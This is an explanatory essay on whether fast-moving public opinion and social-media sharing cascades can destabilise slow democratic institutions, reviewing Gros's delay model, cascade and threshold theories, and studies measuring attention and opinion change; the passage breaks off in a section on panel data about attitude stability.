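# Slow Government and Fast Opinion: Can Social-Media Cascades Destabilise Democracies?

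## The argument and its terms

Public opinion in a democracy can change faster than the government can act on it. Several political theorists, and a physicist who modelled the problem mathematically, have argued that this difference in speed can make democracies unstable. A rumour posted on social media in the morning can spread across the country by evening. A voter angered by the rumour may have to wait three or four years for the next national election, and a law passed by the new parliament may take another year or two to have noticeable effects. This gap is an example of a time-scale mismatch, a large difference between the pace of public opinion or attention and the pace of the institutions that are supposed to respond to it.

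Rumours obviously travel faster than legislation, but it is much less clear whether this difference in speed does any harm, and if so, how. Some recent versions of the argument also blame recommendation algorithms, the software platforms use to choose which posts each user sees.

### Where the argument comes from

The complaint that government lags behind everything else is much older than social media. The political theorist William Scheuerman begins his 2002 article *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* with the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1935 that industrial habits had changed fastest, that political relations had followed at some distance, and that legal methods "have lagged even more". The American theorist Sheldon Wolin restated the complaint in 1997, writing that political time is "out of synch" with the economy and with culture. Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design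 and 'Slow Democracy'*, traces the difficulty in Wolin's account to the time democracy needs for people to deliberate and for somebody to mediate between diverse interests, while the economy and popular culture depend on innovation and replacement.

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa set out a general theory of acceleration in a 2005 book, published in English in 2013 as *Social Acceleration*. He distinguishes three kinds of acceleration, and Scheuerman adopts the same division. Technology speeds up communication, transport and production. Social arrangements change faster, so that people switch occupations several times in a life, whereas their ancestors kept their parents' trade. Daily life also gets faster, as people fit more activities into an hour. In an interview, *Acceleration theory, temporal regimes, and politics today* (2021), by Torres and Rosa, Rosa attributes this acceleration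 to "dynamic stabilization", meaning that a modern society has to grow, innovate and speed up every year just to maintain its existing institutions. He also insists that he does not advocate slowness (a fast ambulance is better than a slow one). Van der Harst uses Rosa's phrase "paradoxes of political time" to summarise the effect on politics, which is that democratic decisions need more time as society accelerates, but the acceleration leaves less time to make them.

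Scheuerman's 2004 book, *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, applied this line of thought to the separation of powers. According to Rhuthmos' summary of the book, Scheuerman argues that high speed unbalances a system whose executive was designed to act quickly and whose legislatures and courts were designed to deliberate.

Claudius Gros (2017), a physicist at Goethe University Frankfurt, gave the argument a mathematical form. He treated a democracy as a system with a time delay and asked when such a system becomes unstable. Wolin and Rosa see a danger that the economy, technology and culture will move too fast for elected governments to steer. Gros is concerned instead with how fast voters' own values change, which could make voters and governments swing back and forth as they react to each other. Evidence that financial markets outrun their regulators would therefore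 support Rosa's argument but have little bearing on Gros's. The version set out below is mostly Gros's, with the older theorists as background.

### The terms

A time scale is the typical time that a process needs to change substantially. Milk goes sour over days and a child outgrows shoes over months; a trending topic lasts for hours and a law for years. Small fluctuations don't count as substantial change, so if support for a policy moves by a point between weekly polls but is back where it began after a year, the time scale of opinion on that policy is not a week. Clock time is the right kind of time for comparing how long a rumour lasts with how long a parliament does. Barbehön and Gebhardt (2026), in *When Is Democracy?*, object that research on speed and democracy tends to equate time with whatever clocks and calendars measure, and so misses how politics shapes people's sense of time.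 That is a fair objection to a theory of democracy as a whole.

In this argument, delay is the time between a change in what the public wants and the government's response to it. The standard example is a shower with a long pipe, where the water gets warmer some seconds after the bather turns the tap. The shower also contains a feedback loop, because the bather adjusts the tap in response to the water's temperature, which then changes again. In politics, the loop runs from opinion to policy and back to opinion. When rents rise, for example, voters demand rent controls, a government introduces them, and voters then judge the results.

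Sensitivity, which Gros writes as β, is how strongly one side of a feedback loop reacts to a given change in the other. A bather who wrenches the tap round when the water turns chilly has a higher sensitivity than one who nudges it.

Faster public opinion could turn an unchanged electoral calendar into a problem that it was not before. A shower with a long pipe shows why. When the water is cold, the bather turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, and turns it further. The water then becomes too hot, so he turns the tap back too far and is soon freezing. Smaller adjustments or a shorter pipe would prevent this. The delay matters only relative to how quickly the bather acts. Someone who adjusts the tap once a minute will hardly notice a five-second delay, whereas someone who adjusts it every second will overshoot badly. Faster public opinion corresponds to adjusting the tap more often, and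 the electoral calendar corresponds to the length of the pipe.

People often confuse collective attention with public opinion. Collective attention is how much a population is talking about, searching for or viewing a topic at a given time, and it can shift within days. Public opinion is what people favour or believe, which surveys and votes measure. Attention can change without opinion changing. After a train crash, half a country may spend the evening reading about rail safety while the share of people who would pay higher taxes for better signals stays the same. A cascade, in which each person's sharing, belief or action prompts more people to do the same, can occur in either attention or opinion.

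### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows. Each premise comes with the kind of evidence that would count against it.

1. Opinion moves faster than it did. Surveys that put the same questions to the public over several decades, and found answers shifting no faster now than before social media, would count against this.
2. Recommendation algorithms add to the speed or the force of opinion. Experiments in which people changed their views just as quickly and as strongly after losing the algorithm from their feeds would count against this.
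3. Institutions respond to opinion only after a long delay. Records of governments routinely changing policy within weeks of a change in what the public wants would count against this.
4. Voters and governments react strongly to each other. Evidence that policy barely follows opinion, or that voters barely notice when policy changes, would count against this.
5. A feedback loop that combines a long delay with a strong reaction is unstable. Realistic models, or well-documented cases, in which such a loop settled down anyway would count against this.

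The conclusion is that fast opinion can destabilise democracies.

The conclusion does not depend on the premise about recommendation algorithms. If opinion is fast, the delay long and the mutual reaction strong, the loop is at risk of instability whether the speed comes from ranked feeds, smartphones, rolling television news or private messaging groups. Gros's model contains no algorithms, and Wolin was writing in 1997, before the platforms that people now worry about existed. The premise does matter for choosing a remedy. If algorithms supply much of the speed, a government or a company can slow opinion down by changing them. If they supply little, the mismatch would remain even if every platform switched to a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first).

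The first premise is also looser than it needs to be. The argument depends on how fast opinion moves relative to the delay in government, not on whether opinion has sped up. Opinion could double its speed and still be slow enough for an electoral cycle to keep up with, or its speed could have been constant for a century and too high throughout. The historical claim helps explain why trouble should appear now, in institutions that worked tolerably for generations.

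The fourth premise limits the argument to governments that follow public opinion closely but late. If politicians ignore voters altogether, as many people complain, opinion does not change policy, the circle is broken, and this kind of instability cannot arise. This makes the argument hard to use as a general indictment of modern politics. An unresponsive government can also cause anger, but that is a different theory of democratic trouble and needs its own evidence.

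### What can happen and what is happening

The conclusion has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that a democracy can become unstable in this way, because some combination of fast opinion, long delay and high sensitivity would make it so. The strong form is that existing democracies have reached that combination or are about to. The weak form rests mainly on the fifth premise, which is mathematical, and on the assumption that a real country could reach that combination. The strong form needs measurements of how fast opinion moves, how long governments take to respond, and how strongly each side reacts.

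Gros argues for the weak claim and is cautious about the strong one. He writes that instabilities "may develop" once the electorate's values change quickly enough. He calls instability inevitable for democracies that combine ever faster opinion change with a high sensitivity to departures from mainstream values, but this conclusion follows from his assumptions and does not show how many countries satisfy them.

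Later accounts of the claim are less cautious. The journal that published the paper promoted it in an EPJ B highlight, *Greater government responsiveness is paramount to maintaining stable societies*, which says Gros "finds" that the internet and smartphones have made people form political opinions more quickly, but this acceleration is an assumption he built into the model. In public debate, the claim is often no longer conditional at all. Engelsberg Ideas' *Can democracy cope with an age of impatience?* describes democratic systems as already "struggling to meet the demand for speed".

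The meaning of "destabilise" can shift similarly. In dynamical systems theory, a system is unstable if it does not return to its resting state after a push. A country whose policies lurch back and forth could fit that description while still holding free elections. A further argument is needed to show that such instability would end democracy. Complexity Science Hub's *Complexity science can help to understand democracy* quotes the mathematician Karoline Wiesner as saying that "we lack the theory" of how a democracy destabilises until it is no longer one.

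### Whether the gap is a fault at all

Some writers argue that a difference in speed is not a problem in itself. LSE's *Lies are fast, truth is slow* (2017) describes the separation of powers in a liberal democracy as "also a separation of times", in which parliaments, universities, the media and finance keep different timetables and the slower ones protect deliberation from the faster ones. The same essay warns that slowness, too, can become authoritarian, through the weight of tradition. The five premises are compatible with the view that a difference in speed is not harmful by itself. A long delay combined with a mild reaction is harmless on Gros's account, and may be what a constitution's designers intended.

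Saward criticises the older theorists more directly. He argues that the thesis that politics has fallen out of step with society "badly oversimplifies", because speed is a poor guide to what a state can control. Governments can regulate fast-moving private investment within their borders, but they struggle with an ageing population and a warming climate, both of which develop over decades. This objection is serious for Wolin and Rosa, who argue that speed is what prevents governments from steering society. It is less serious for Gros, because he attributes the problem to the timing of a reaction rather than the difficulty of the task.

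Another of Saward's points, that politicians manage how fast they appear to act, does bear on Gros. A mayor may publicly announce urgent measures while privately consulting slowly and widely. If voters respond to the announcement, the delay they experience is a day or two, even when the measure takes a year. An analyst who counted only the months until a law took effect would then overstate the delay in the loop. This may not work for long, since voters who heard the promise can also notice that nothing has come of it.

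Zielonka (2023), in *The challenge of instant democracy*, directly disputes the claim that governments are slow. He complains that Europe has for years been governed in a rush, largely by decree and with little parliamentary oversight, as one crisis followed another. He mentions the merger of Switzerland's two largest banks, which the authorities arranged practically over a weekend. Van Kersbergen, in a research proposal titled *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, describes a dilemma in which governments either bypass democratic procedure to act quickly or follow it and solve problems too late. He adds that the literature on acceleration and democracy has been too speculative to inspire solid empirical research.

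Zielonka's examples weaken the third premise less than they seem to. A bank rescue responds to a financial emergency, but the argument concerns how long governments take to respond to a change in what the public wants. The same state could save a bank in two days and take ten years to respond to voters who want cheaper housing. But if governments increasingly responded to public anger by decree within days, the long delay would disappear, and the complaint about them would have to be about something other than slowness.

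## How posts spread in cascades

Researchers use the word cascade for three processes. In a sharing cascade, people pass on a post. In an informational cascade, people copy others' choices and disregard their own information. In a threshold cascade, people act once enough others have acted. Somebody can share a rumour without believing it, or believe it without joining a protest about it, so a fast sharing cascade is weak evidence that opinion is changing fast.

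### Sharing and copying

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, define a cascade on Twitter as an unbroken chain of retweets with a single origin. If ten people post the same rumour separately and nobody retweets them, the rumour has ten cascades of size one. The size of a cascade is the number of users in it, its depth is the length of its longest chain, and its breadth is the largest number of users at any one depth. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* also uses structural virality, the average distance between pairs of points in the cascade. This is low when thousands of people repost directly from one celebrity, and high when a post travels through long chains of acquaintances.

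The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described informational cascades in a 1992 article, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Suppose the residents of a street decide, one after another, whether to boil their tap water. At the outset, the water is equally likely to be contaminated or clean. Each resident has a private clue, such as the taste, which is right 60% of the time, and can see what earlier neighbours did but not why.

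The first resident follows her own clue. The second makes the same choice if his clue agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the two clues cancel out. If both boil their water, the third resident should boil hers even if it tastes fine, because two neighbours' choices outweigh her one clue. The fourth resident therefore learns nothing new from her choice and is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after him. The residents settle on the wrong choice about 37% of the time, while a majority vote of a hundred such clues would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

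Everyone on this street is acting reasonably, but hundreds of people may be relying on the clues of two. Because the consensus rests on so little evidence, a single published laboratory test can overturn it. An informational cascade can therefore produce the abrupt reversals of belief that would worry Gros. In the model, however, people see each other's choices but not their reasons, whereas people on social media constantly give each other reasons, including many bad ones.

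### Granovetter's crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) considers people whose decision to join in depends on how many others already have. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before they do. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also applies the idea to strikes, voting, migration and walking out of boring lectures.

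Suppose 100 people are in a square, and their thresholds for joining a riot are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with a threshold of 2. The riot grows by one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

If somebody with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the window still gets broken, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Although the two crowds have 99 members in common, Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming the first riot on a crowd of radicals and reporting in the second case that a lone troublemaker broke a window while solid citizens looked on.

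The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the proportion of the crowd that has joined by step t, and let F(x) be the proportion whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The same jumpiness appears with less contrived thresholds. Granovetter also considers a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the rule gives a riot of about four people. If it is 13, practically everybody riots, although the average person is no keener than before.

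Real people don't follow their thresholds this rigidly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a small amount of randomness to individual behaviour and found that the crowd became less sensitive to small changes in its membership, and so more predictable. For example, somebody in the second crowd above with a threshold of 2 might join the lone rioter on a whim and restart the sequence. So one missing person is less likely to stop a real riot than a riot in the original model.

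Granovetter's simple model also cannot produce swings, because nobody who joins the riot ever leaves. The number of rioters can only rise and then settle. A threshold cascade can explain a sudden jump, but the swings in Gros's argument require something more, such as a government that reacts late.

### Hidden preferences

In the 1991 article *Now Out of Never*, the economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People living under a dictatorship often hide what they want, which Kuran calls preference falsification. A woman who loathes the regime applauds at the parade because she could lose her job for an honest remark. She would stop pretending if enough other people did, but nobody else can tell how many that is, and she may not know herself.

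Neither a government nor its opponents can tell from the number of people applauding whether the crowd is Granovetter's first or his second. Kuran cites a survey, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

Preference falsification should be a smaller problem in a democracy, because secret ballots and anonymous surveys let people express unpopular views with little risk. But people's thresholds for action remain hidden. A minister may learn from a poll that 60% of voters dislike a new fuel tax, but not whether any of them will block a motorway over it.

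Kuran's account also suggests that a sudden uprising does not prove that opinion moves quickly. Private opinion may have barely changed for years, while people's willingness to show it changed within a week. A government brought down in this way had plenty of time to respond to its citizens, but it did not know what they wanted because they had concealed it, and a faster legislature would not have solved that problem.

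Threshold models are easier to apply after an uprising than before one. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) discusses the problems with cascade models, which he names as one of the strongest currents in the debate over the Arab Spring. Granovetter himself says his models do not explain where people's preferences come from. Since nobody measured the thresholds of the crowds in Tunis or Cairo beforehand, an analyst can choose thresholds afterwards to fit almost any outcome.

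### The arithmetic of sharing

Suppose that each share of a post prompts R further shares on average. Count the original post as the first share. It prompts R shares, those prompt R² more, and so on, so the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R),

as long as R is below 1. If R is 0.5, the expected total is 2. If R is 0.9, it is 10, and if R is 0.99, it is 100. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 makes each share only a tenth more productive, yet the expected total grows tenfold. When R is close to 1, a slightly better headline or a small change in how a platform ranks posts can make a great difference to how far a post travels.

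Posts vary widely around the expected total. If the number of further shares follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for random, independent events, about 41% of posts with an R of 0.9 get no shares at all, while a few get hundreds.

R determines how many shares a post gets on average, but not how quickly it gets them. A post with an R of 0.9 gets ten shares on average whether each round of sharing takes a minute or a day. People tend to mean both reach and speed when they call something viral. A technology that only shortened each round would make the same cascades happen sooner without making them bigger.

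When R is above 1, the formula no longer works (for an R of 1.5 it would give minus two shares), because each round is larger on average than the last. With an R of 1.5, the tenth round has an expected 58 shares and the twentieth more than 3,000. Under the same assumption about randomness, about 42% of such posts still die out early by chance. The rest grow until they run short of new readers. As more of the people who see the post have already seen it, R falls, and once it is below 1 the cascade dies away.

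Cascades on real platforms can stop well before they run out of people to reach. *Social Contagion* (2012), a study of Twitter and the news-sharing site Digg, reports that sharing on Digg departs from the standard "independent cascade" model, in which every friend who shares a story gives the user a fresh chance of sharing it too. This severely limits the size of cascades. *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades* (Liang, 2021) examines whether people's influence on each other weakens as a message gets further from its source. Either effect would lower R even while most people had not seen the post.

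### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known measurements of sharing cascades come from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, who studied about 126,000 cascades that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. About 3 million people tweeted the stories more than 4.5 million times. The researchers collected replies that linked to the websites of six fact-checking organisations, traced each reply back to the tweet it answered, and gathered all the retweets of that tweet. They could then compare stories the fact-checkers had judged true with those judged false.

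False stories spread more than true ones on every measure. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False political stories spread most of all, reaching 20,000 people nearly three times faster than other false stories reached 10,000.

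Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after adjusting for several characteristics of the original poster. Users who spread false stories had fewer followers on average and were less active, so popular accounts do not explain the difference. Automated accounts do not explain it either, since they sped up true and false stories equally. The researchers suspected that novelty was the reason, but did not claim to have shown that it causes retweets. False stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust.

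A 70% advantage in each round can produce a much larger advantage in the total. If a true story had an R of 0.5 and a false one had an R of 0.85, the expected total would be 2 for the true story and nearly 7 for the false one.

A cascade that reaches more people will usually also be deeper and broader, so the separate findings about size, depth and breadth might all be one finding. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander tested this in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) by comparing true and false cascades of equal size in the same Twitter data. The structural differences almost vanished. Matching on size does not always remove such differences. When they did the same for cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions, the differences between those types of content remained.

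In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains the result with simulations of two standard models of contagion. Raising R makes large cascades more common. But among cascades with the same final size, such as 100 people, any particular branching pattern is just as likely with a high R as with a low one. The Twitter data are consistent with true and false news spreading by much the same process, except that people are more likely to pass on false news.

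Juul and Ugander's reanalysis found that the difference in speed between true and false news disappeared only when they compared stories with the same total reach. In March 2022, a feature in the journal *Science* misreported this, stating that the difference in both speed and reach had disappeared. Daniel Engber, a journalist at The Atlantic, tweeted that the original study was wrong, and his tweet spread widely before *Science* issued a correction. Engber described the mistake in *Sorry I Lied About Fake News* (2022). Juul told him that he had repeated the original analysis and got the same result, that false news reached more people and did so faster.

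Both results can be true because they compare different sets of cascades. The time taken to reach 1,500 people can be measured only for cascades that get that far, and the false ones among them tend to reach larger totals. A cascade on its way to 50,000 people will usually pass 1,500 sooner than one that stops at 1,600. So a false story picked at random is likely to spread further and faster than a true one, but a false story spreads no faster than a true story that reaches the same number of people.

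According to Engber, Deb Roy, one of the original researchers, warned soon after publication that people were over-interpreting these findings, because they apply most clearly to stories that somebody had thought worth a formal fact-check. Depth and breadth are also hard to measure because Twitter, now X, credits every reshare to the original poster, as *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out. If Bob reshares Ann's post and Carol reshares it after seeing it on Bob's page, the data show Carol resharing from Ann. Researchers have to guess the missing links, and their guesses get less reliable as cascades grow.

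The comparison between true and false news is a fairly minor issue for the argument about democracy. A true report that a minister took bribes could enrage voters as quickly as an invented one, and leave the government as little time to respond. The study is good evidence that misinformation has an advantage on Twitter, but it does not compare Twitter with an earlier period, so it cannot show that either kind of news spreads faster than it used to.

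### Attention that comes from outside

A topic can also become popular without much of a cascade. When a football final ends, a million people may post about it because they all watched it, even if hardly any of them have seen another person's post.

Lehmann, Ramasco and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamical Classes of Collective Attention in Twitter*, tried to separate the two possibilities. They picked 115 hashtags with an isolated peak in daily use from about 130 million tweets sent between November 2008 and May 2009, then measured how much of each hashtag's activity came before, on and after the peak day. The hashtags fell into four groups. Talk about the Masters golf tournament built up beforehand and then collapsed. Talk about a school shooting in the German town of Winnenden began suddenly and faded gradually. Interest in the film *Watchmen* rose and fell around its release date, and nearly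 all the tweets about the 2009 State of the Union address came on the day itself.

The researchers also traced the hashtags through the follower network. They concluded that person-to-person spread played a minor role and that outside factors, such as events and the mass media, drove most of the hashtags' popularity.

Over minutes, users' reactions to each other matter more. *Unraveling the Origin of Social Bursts in Collective Attention* (De Domenico and Altmann, 2020) counted tweets minute by minute during nine major events, including the election of Pope Francis and the 2015 Paris attacks. Activity spiked sharply, more often because of retweets and replies than because of independent posts. The spikes from retweets and replies lasted less than five minutes on average, which is too short for long chains of sharing, so the paper attributes them mainly to the poster's immediate followers.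 Its model reproduced the largest spikes only when users also reacted more readily to prominent accounts.

The two studies fit together reasonably well. An outside event determines the day a topic takes off, and people's reactions to each other make the discussion fluctuate more from minute to minute. However, De Domenico and Altmann chose events that were bound to attract attention, so we can learn little from their data about rumours that start without such an event. Lehmann and colleagues used tweets from Twitter's early years, long before feeds ordered by algorithm were common. If outside events still drive most peaks, many surges of attention would still happen if sharing were slower, because people would hear about a bombing or a resignation anyway.

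### How long a post lasts

The half-life of a post is the time it takes to collect half of its eventual views, comments or likes. The best-documented figures for X date from early 2023, when it was still called Twitter and had begun to publish view counts. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly checked the view counts of the same tweets. On average, views per second peaked 72 seconds after posting, and the median half-life was about 80 minutes. After a day, about 95% of tweets had practically stopped collecting views.

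News videos keep drawing views for longer. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) measured how long news videos took to get half of their first day's views. A quarter took four hours or less, and country averages ranged from 4 to 15 hours. These figures exclude views after the first day. A video that gained views at a steady rate would take 12 hours, so an average of 15 means that views in that country came faster later in the first day.

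Discussion on TikTok goes on for days. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026) compared videos that spread fear about food with other videos about food. Half of the comments on a frightening video arrived within 1.82 days, compared with 1.03 days for an ordinary one. The frightening videos had fewer views, with a median of 1,033 compared with 2,741, but viewers shared them at a higher rate. Discussion of some frightening videos lasted much longer. In one with 693,000 views, a clinician called a brand of crisps garbage, and half of the comments came more than 234 days after the clinician posted it.

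*Short-video Propagation Influence Rating* (2025) followed short videos for three weeks and found that likes levelled off by about the tenth day. Almost all the videos had peaked within two weeks. Short videos also compete with many others for attention. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) estimated that users uploaded about 269 million posts on one day in April 2024, and the average post in its sample had roughly 2,500 views.

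These studies count different things, so their half-lives cannot be used to rank platforms. For instance, comments can keep arriving long after most viewers have left. Together, the studies put the lifetime of a typical post between an hour or two and a couple of weeks. Tweets are at the fast end, and a four-year parliamentary term would contain about 26,000 of their half-lives.

However, that number is a poor measure of the time-scale mismatch, because a topic can outlast every post about it as new posts replace old ones. A voter may also still be angry about a hospital closure at the next election, long after they stopped reading about it.

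## Whether opinion has sped up or only attention

The argument's first premise is that opinion moves faster than it used to, but most of the evidence people offer for it is about attention. The whole country may spend the rest of the day talking about a cabinet minister's embarrassing mishap at a photo call without any change in the polls the following week.

### Shorter stays at the top

*Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that attention has sped up. It uses about 43 billion tweets to list the 50 most used hashtags in every hour from 2013 to 2016. That gives 365 × 24 × 50 = 438,000 places a year. In 2013, 25,031 different hashtags filled them, averaging 17.5 hours each in the top 50. In 2016, 36,703 hashtags filled the same number of places, and the average fell to 11.9 hours. These figures add up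 separate appearances, so a hashtag that returned for an hour every Friday would count as having stayed for 52 hours.

Over the four years, hashtags rose to their peaks and fell away faster, but the average height of those peaks hardly changed. The researchers found similar changes in phrases from a century of books, four decades of Hollywood ticket sales, Google searches and comments on Reddit. However, traffic to Wikipedia articles and citations of scientific papers showed almost no acceleration. The researchers suggest that popularity matters less when people are looking for knowledge. If people had simply lost the ability to concentrate, traffic to Wikipedia would presumably have sped up too.

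To explain the pattern, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues adapted an ecological model of species competing for food, with topics as the species and attention as the food. People imitate each other, so a topic with many posts attracts more. They also get bored, so a topic with many recent posts loses its appeal, which the researchers call saturation. Because topics compete, others can grow when people tire of one.

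The simplest version of the model has one topic and an audience that never forgets what it has seen. The height of the topic's peak then depends on how fast people produce content relative to how fast they consume it. If both rates double, the peak stays the same height, but the topic rises and falls in half the time. This is roughly what happened on Twitter. Weekly tweets containing a top-50 hashtag also doubled, from two million in late 2013 to four million by the end of 2016.

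No other setting in the full model had the same effect. A shorter public memory made the peaks higher, stronger competition lowered the whole curve, and more topics reduced both the peaks and the slopes. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues therefore attribute the acceleration mainly to people producing and consuming more content. This is an argument by elimination, so it can rule out only the causes included in the model, and the model does not include ranking algorithms. *Social Physics*, a review from October 2026, still cites the 2019 finding as its evidence of acceleration and adds that ranking algorithms often shorten attention cycles further.

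Later work on individual users supports the production part of the explanation. Wolf, Lorenz-Spreen and Lehmann followed 600,000 Twitter users between 2012 and 2019 in *Successive cohorts of Twitter users show increasing activity and shrinking content horizons* (2021). Each year's newcomers tweeted more than earlier newcomers had at the same stage, and stopped using a given hashtag sooner. But people's activity stayed fairly stable for years after they joined. Twitter seems to have sped up largely because newcomers were increasingly active, although the researchers warn that their data cannot establish causes.

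This makes it risky to use Twitter hashtags to measure public attention. A platform can speed up because its membership changes, even if nobody outside it changes their behaviour. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) followed the same users of the social network Bluesky as a new geopolitical conflict began. It concludes that an apparent shift in collective attention can come from a change in who takes part.

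Attention in the news media shows no comparable trend. Cook, Das Sarma and colleagues (2012), in *Your Two Weeks of Fame and Your Grandmother's*, searched more than 60 million news articles for people's names, expecting to find that fame had become shorter. They measured the length of a person's fame in two ways. The first method starts from the week in which a name appears most often and extends in both directions until mentions fall below a tenth of that peak. The second finds the longest period in which the name never goes a week without a mention. For Marilyn Monroe, the first gives six weeks around her death in 1962, and the second gives nearly ten years of stardom.

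The typical duration of fame fell somewhat in the early twentieth century, perhaps because of the telegraph and telephone. From 1940 to 2010 it did not fall, and the most famous people stayed in the news slightly longer. This result and the one from Twitter can both be right, because Cook and colleagues counted in weeks and could not have detected attention to a topic shortening by five or six hours. Their data also end before the Twitter data begin. Attention to short-lived topics may have become shorter while interest in a person or a running story lasted as long as before.

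### Faster albums

Gros has also looked for acceleration outside politics. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that albums stayed on the main American chart for about 13 weeks on average in 1990, but only about five by 2014. In the five years to 1988, an album that reached number one took 11 weeks on average to get there. Thirty years later, nearly every number-one album entered the chart at the top, and 41 albums a year reached number one, up from about 11.

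Then the chart's publisher, Billboard, began to count streaming as well as sales, and the trend towards faster turnover reversed. The British and Dutch charts showed a similar but weaker effect when they included streaming, while the German chart did not. Sales record when people buy an album, whereas streams record how often they listen to it. A fan who plays an album for two years adds to only one week's sales but to about a hundred weeks of streaming. The sales charts may therefore have shown people buying albums faster while their tastes changed no faster than before. Schneider and Gros themselves point out that buying an album used to require a trip to a shop.

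In 1991, at about the time when turnover began to climb, Billboard replaced its telephone survey of record shops with a new source of sales data. The change may explain part of the rise, but not all of it, because turnover on the German chart rose in much the same way. Turnover on the British chart, however, showed no pronounced trend over its full history, although it has risen in the past two decades.

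Schneider and Gros suggest that political opinion may have sped up too, which they would find worrying. Album sales are weak evidence that it has. People can buy a new record and still like the one they bought last month, but a voter who comes to oppose nuclear power has to stop supporting it. A number-one album is more like the week's most discussed news story, so the charts are a better guide to attention than to opinion.

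### The most important issue facing Britain

Surveys test the premise more directly. Every month the polling company Ipsos MORI asks about a thousand British adults to name the most important issue facing the country. Camargo, John and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda*, used the answers from 1985 to 2016 to measure how many issues the public's concern is spread across and how much the mix changes.

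For the number of issues, they borrowed a formula from information theory. If pᵢ is the share of people who name issue i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and the effective number of issues is 2ᴴ.

Suppose half the public names the economy, a quarter names health and a quarter names crime. H is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, and 2 to the power of 1.5 is about 2.8. Public concern is as spread out as it would be among 2.8 equally important issues. The effective number of issues would be 3 if each had a third of the answers, and about 1.5 if the economy had 90% and the others 5% each.

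This number can stay the same when public attention moves from one issue to another. If the economy falls from a half to a quarter the next month and health rises from a quarter to a half, the effective number is still 2.8. Camargo and colleagues therefore used a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to compare one month with the next. For each issue, they multiplied its new share by the base-2 logarithm of its new share divided by its old one, then added up the results. Here the sum is 0.25 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.25. If the economy had fallen only to 45% and health had risen only to 30%, the divergence would have been about 0.01. That shift is a fifth of the size, but its divergence is about 24 times smaller, so the measure highlights large, sudden shifts and gives little weight to routine ones.

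The effective number of issues in Britain rose slowly, from about 9 in 1993 to 11 or 12 in 2015. The divergence, which measures how fast the mix of issues changed, showed no trend. It jumped after the IRA attacks of 1990–91 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some earlier jumps came only from Ipsos MORI adding new issues to its list. The financial crisis of 2008 barely affected it, because the economy took two years to become the public's main concern. In Germany, the effective number rose from 9 in 2010 to about 12 in 2014, then fell sharply as migration came to dominate the answers. The divergence showed no sustained trend there either.

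An earlier draft, *Volatility in the Issue Attention Economy* (2018), by Camargo, Hale and colleagues, gave the same figures for the effective number in both countries, but concluded that there were some grounds for thinking volatility had increased. The published version is more sceptical, and suggests that people may always tend to perceive more volatility than researchers can measure. It also replaces five years of articles from The Guardian with 65 years from The Times, in which topics changed from month to month at a roughly constant rate. The German magazine Der Spiegel showed a slow increase, but it was sharpest in the 1960s, long before social media. The British polling data end in 2016, so they cannot rule out an acceleration since the Brexit referendum.

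Naming the most important issue is also different from taking a side on it. A woman may name crime in March and hospitals in April without changing the policies she wants on either. *Emotional Reactions and the Pulse of Public Opinion* (2010) also notes that such answers do not distinguish how important an issue is from how badly things are going. So these polls measure something between attention and opinion. They are evidence against the idea that the public's priorities change faster than they used to, but they contain little information about its views on policy.

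### How rarely people change their minds

Different kinds of opinion move at different speeds. *Emotional Reactions and the Pulse of Public Opinion* contrasts approval ratings, which react quickly to events, with positions on policy, which can take decades to shift as one generation replaces another. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey had stopped asking about it.

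Such a change can happen because people change their minds or because younger people with different views replace older people who die. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for people changing their minds. They used 183 questions and scales that the General Social Survey put to the same people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Most concerned attitudes, though some were about habits such as churchgoing.

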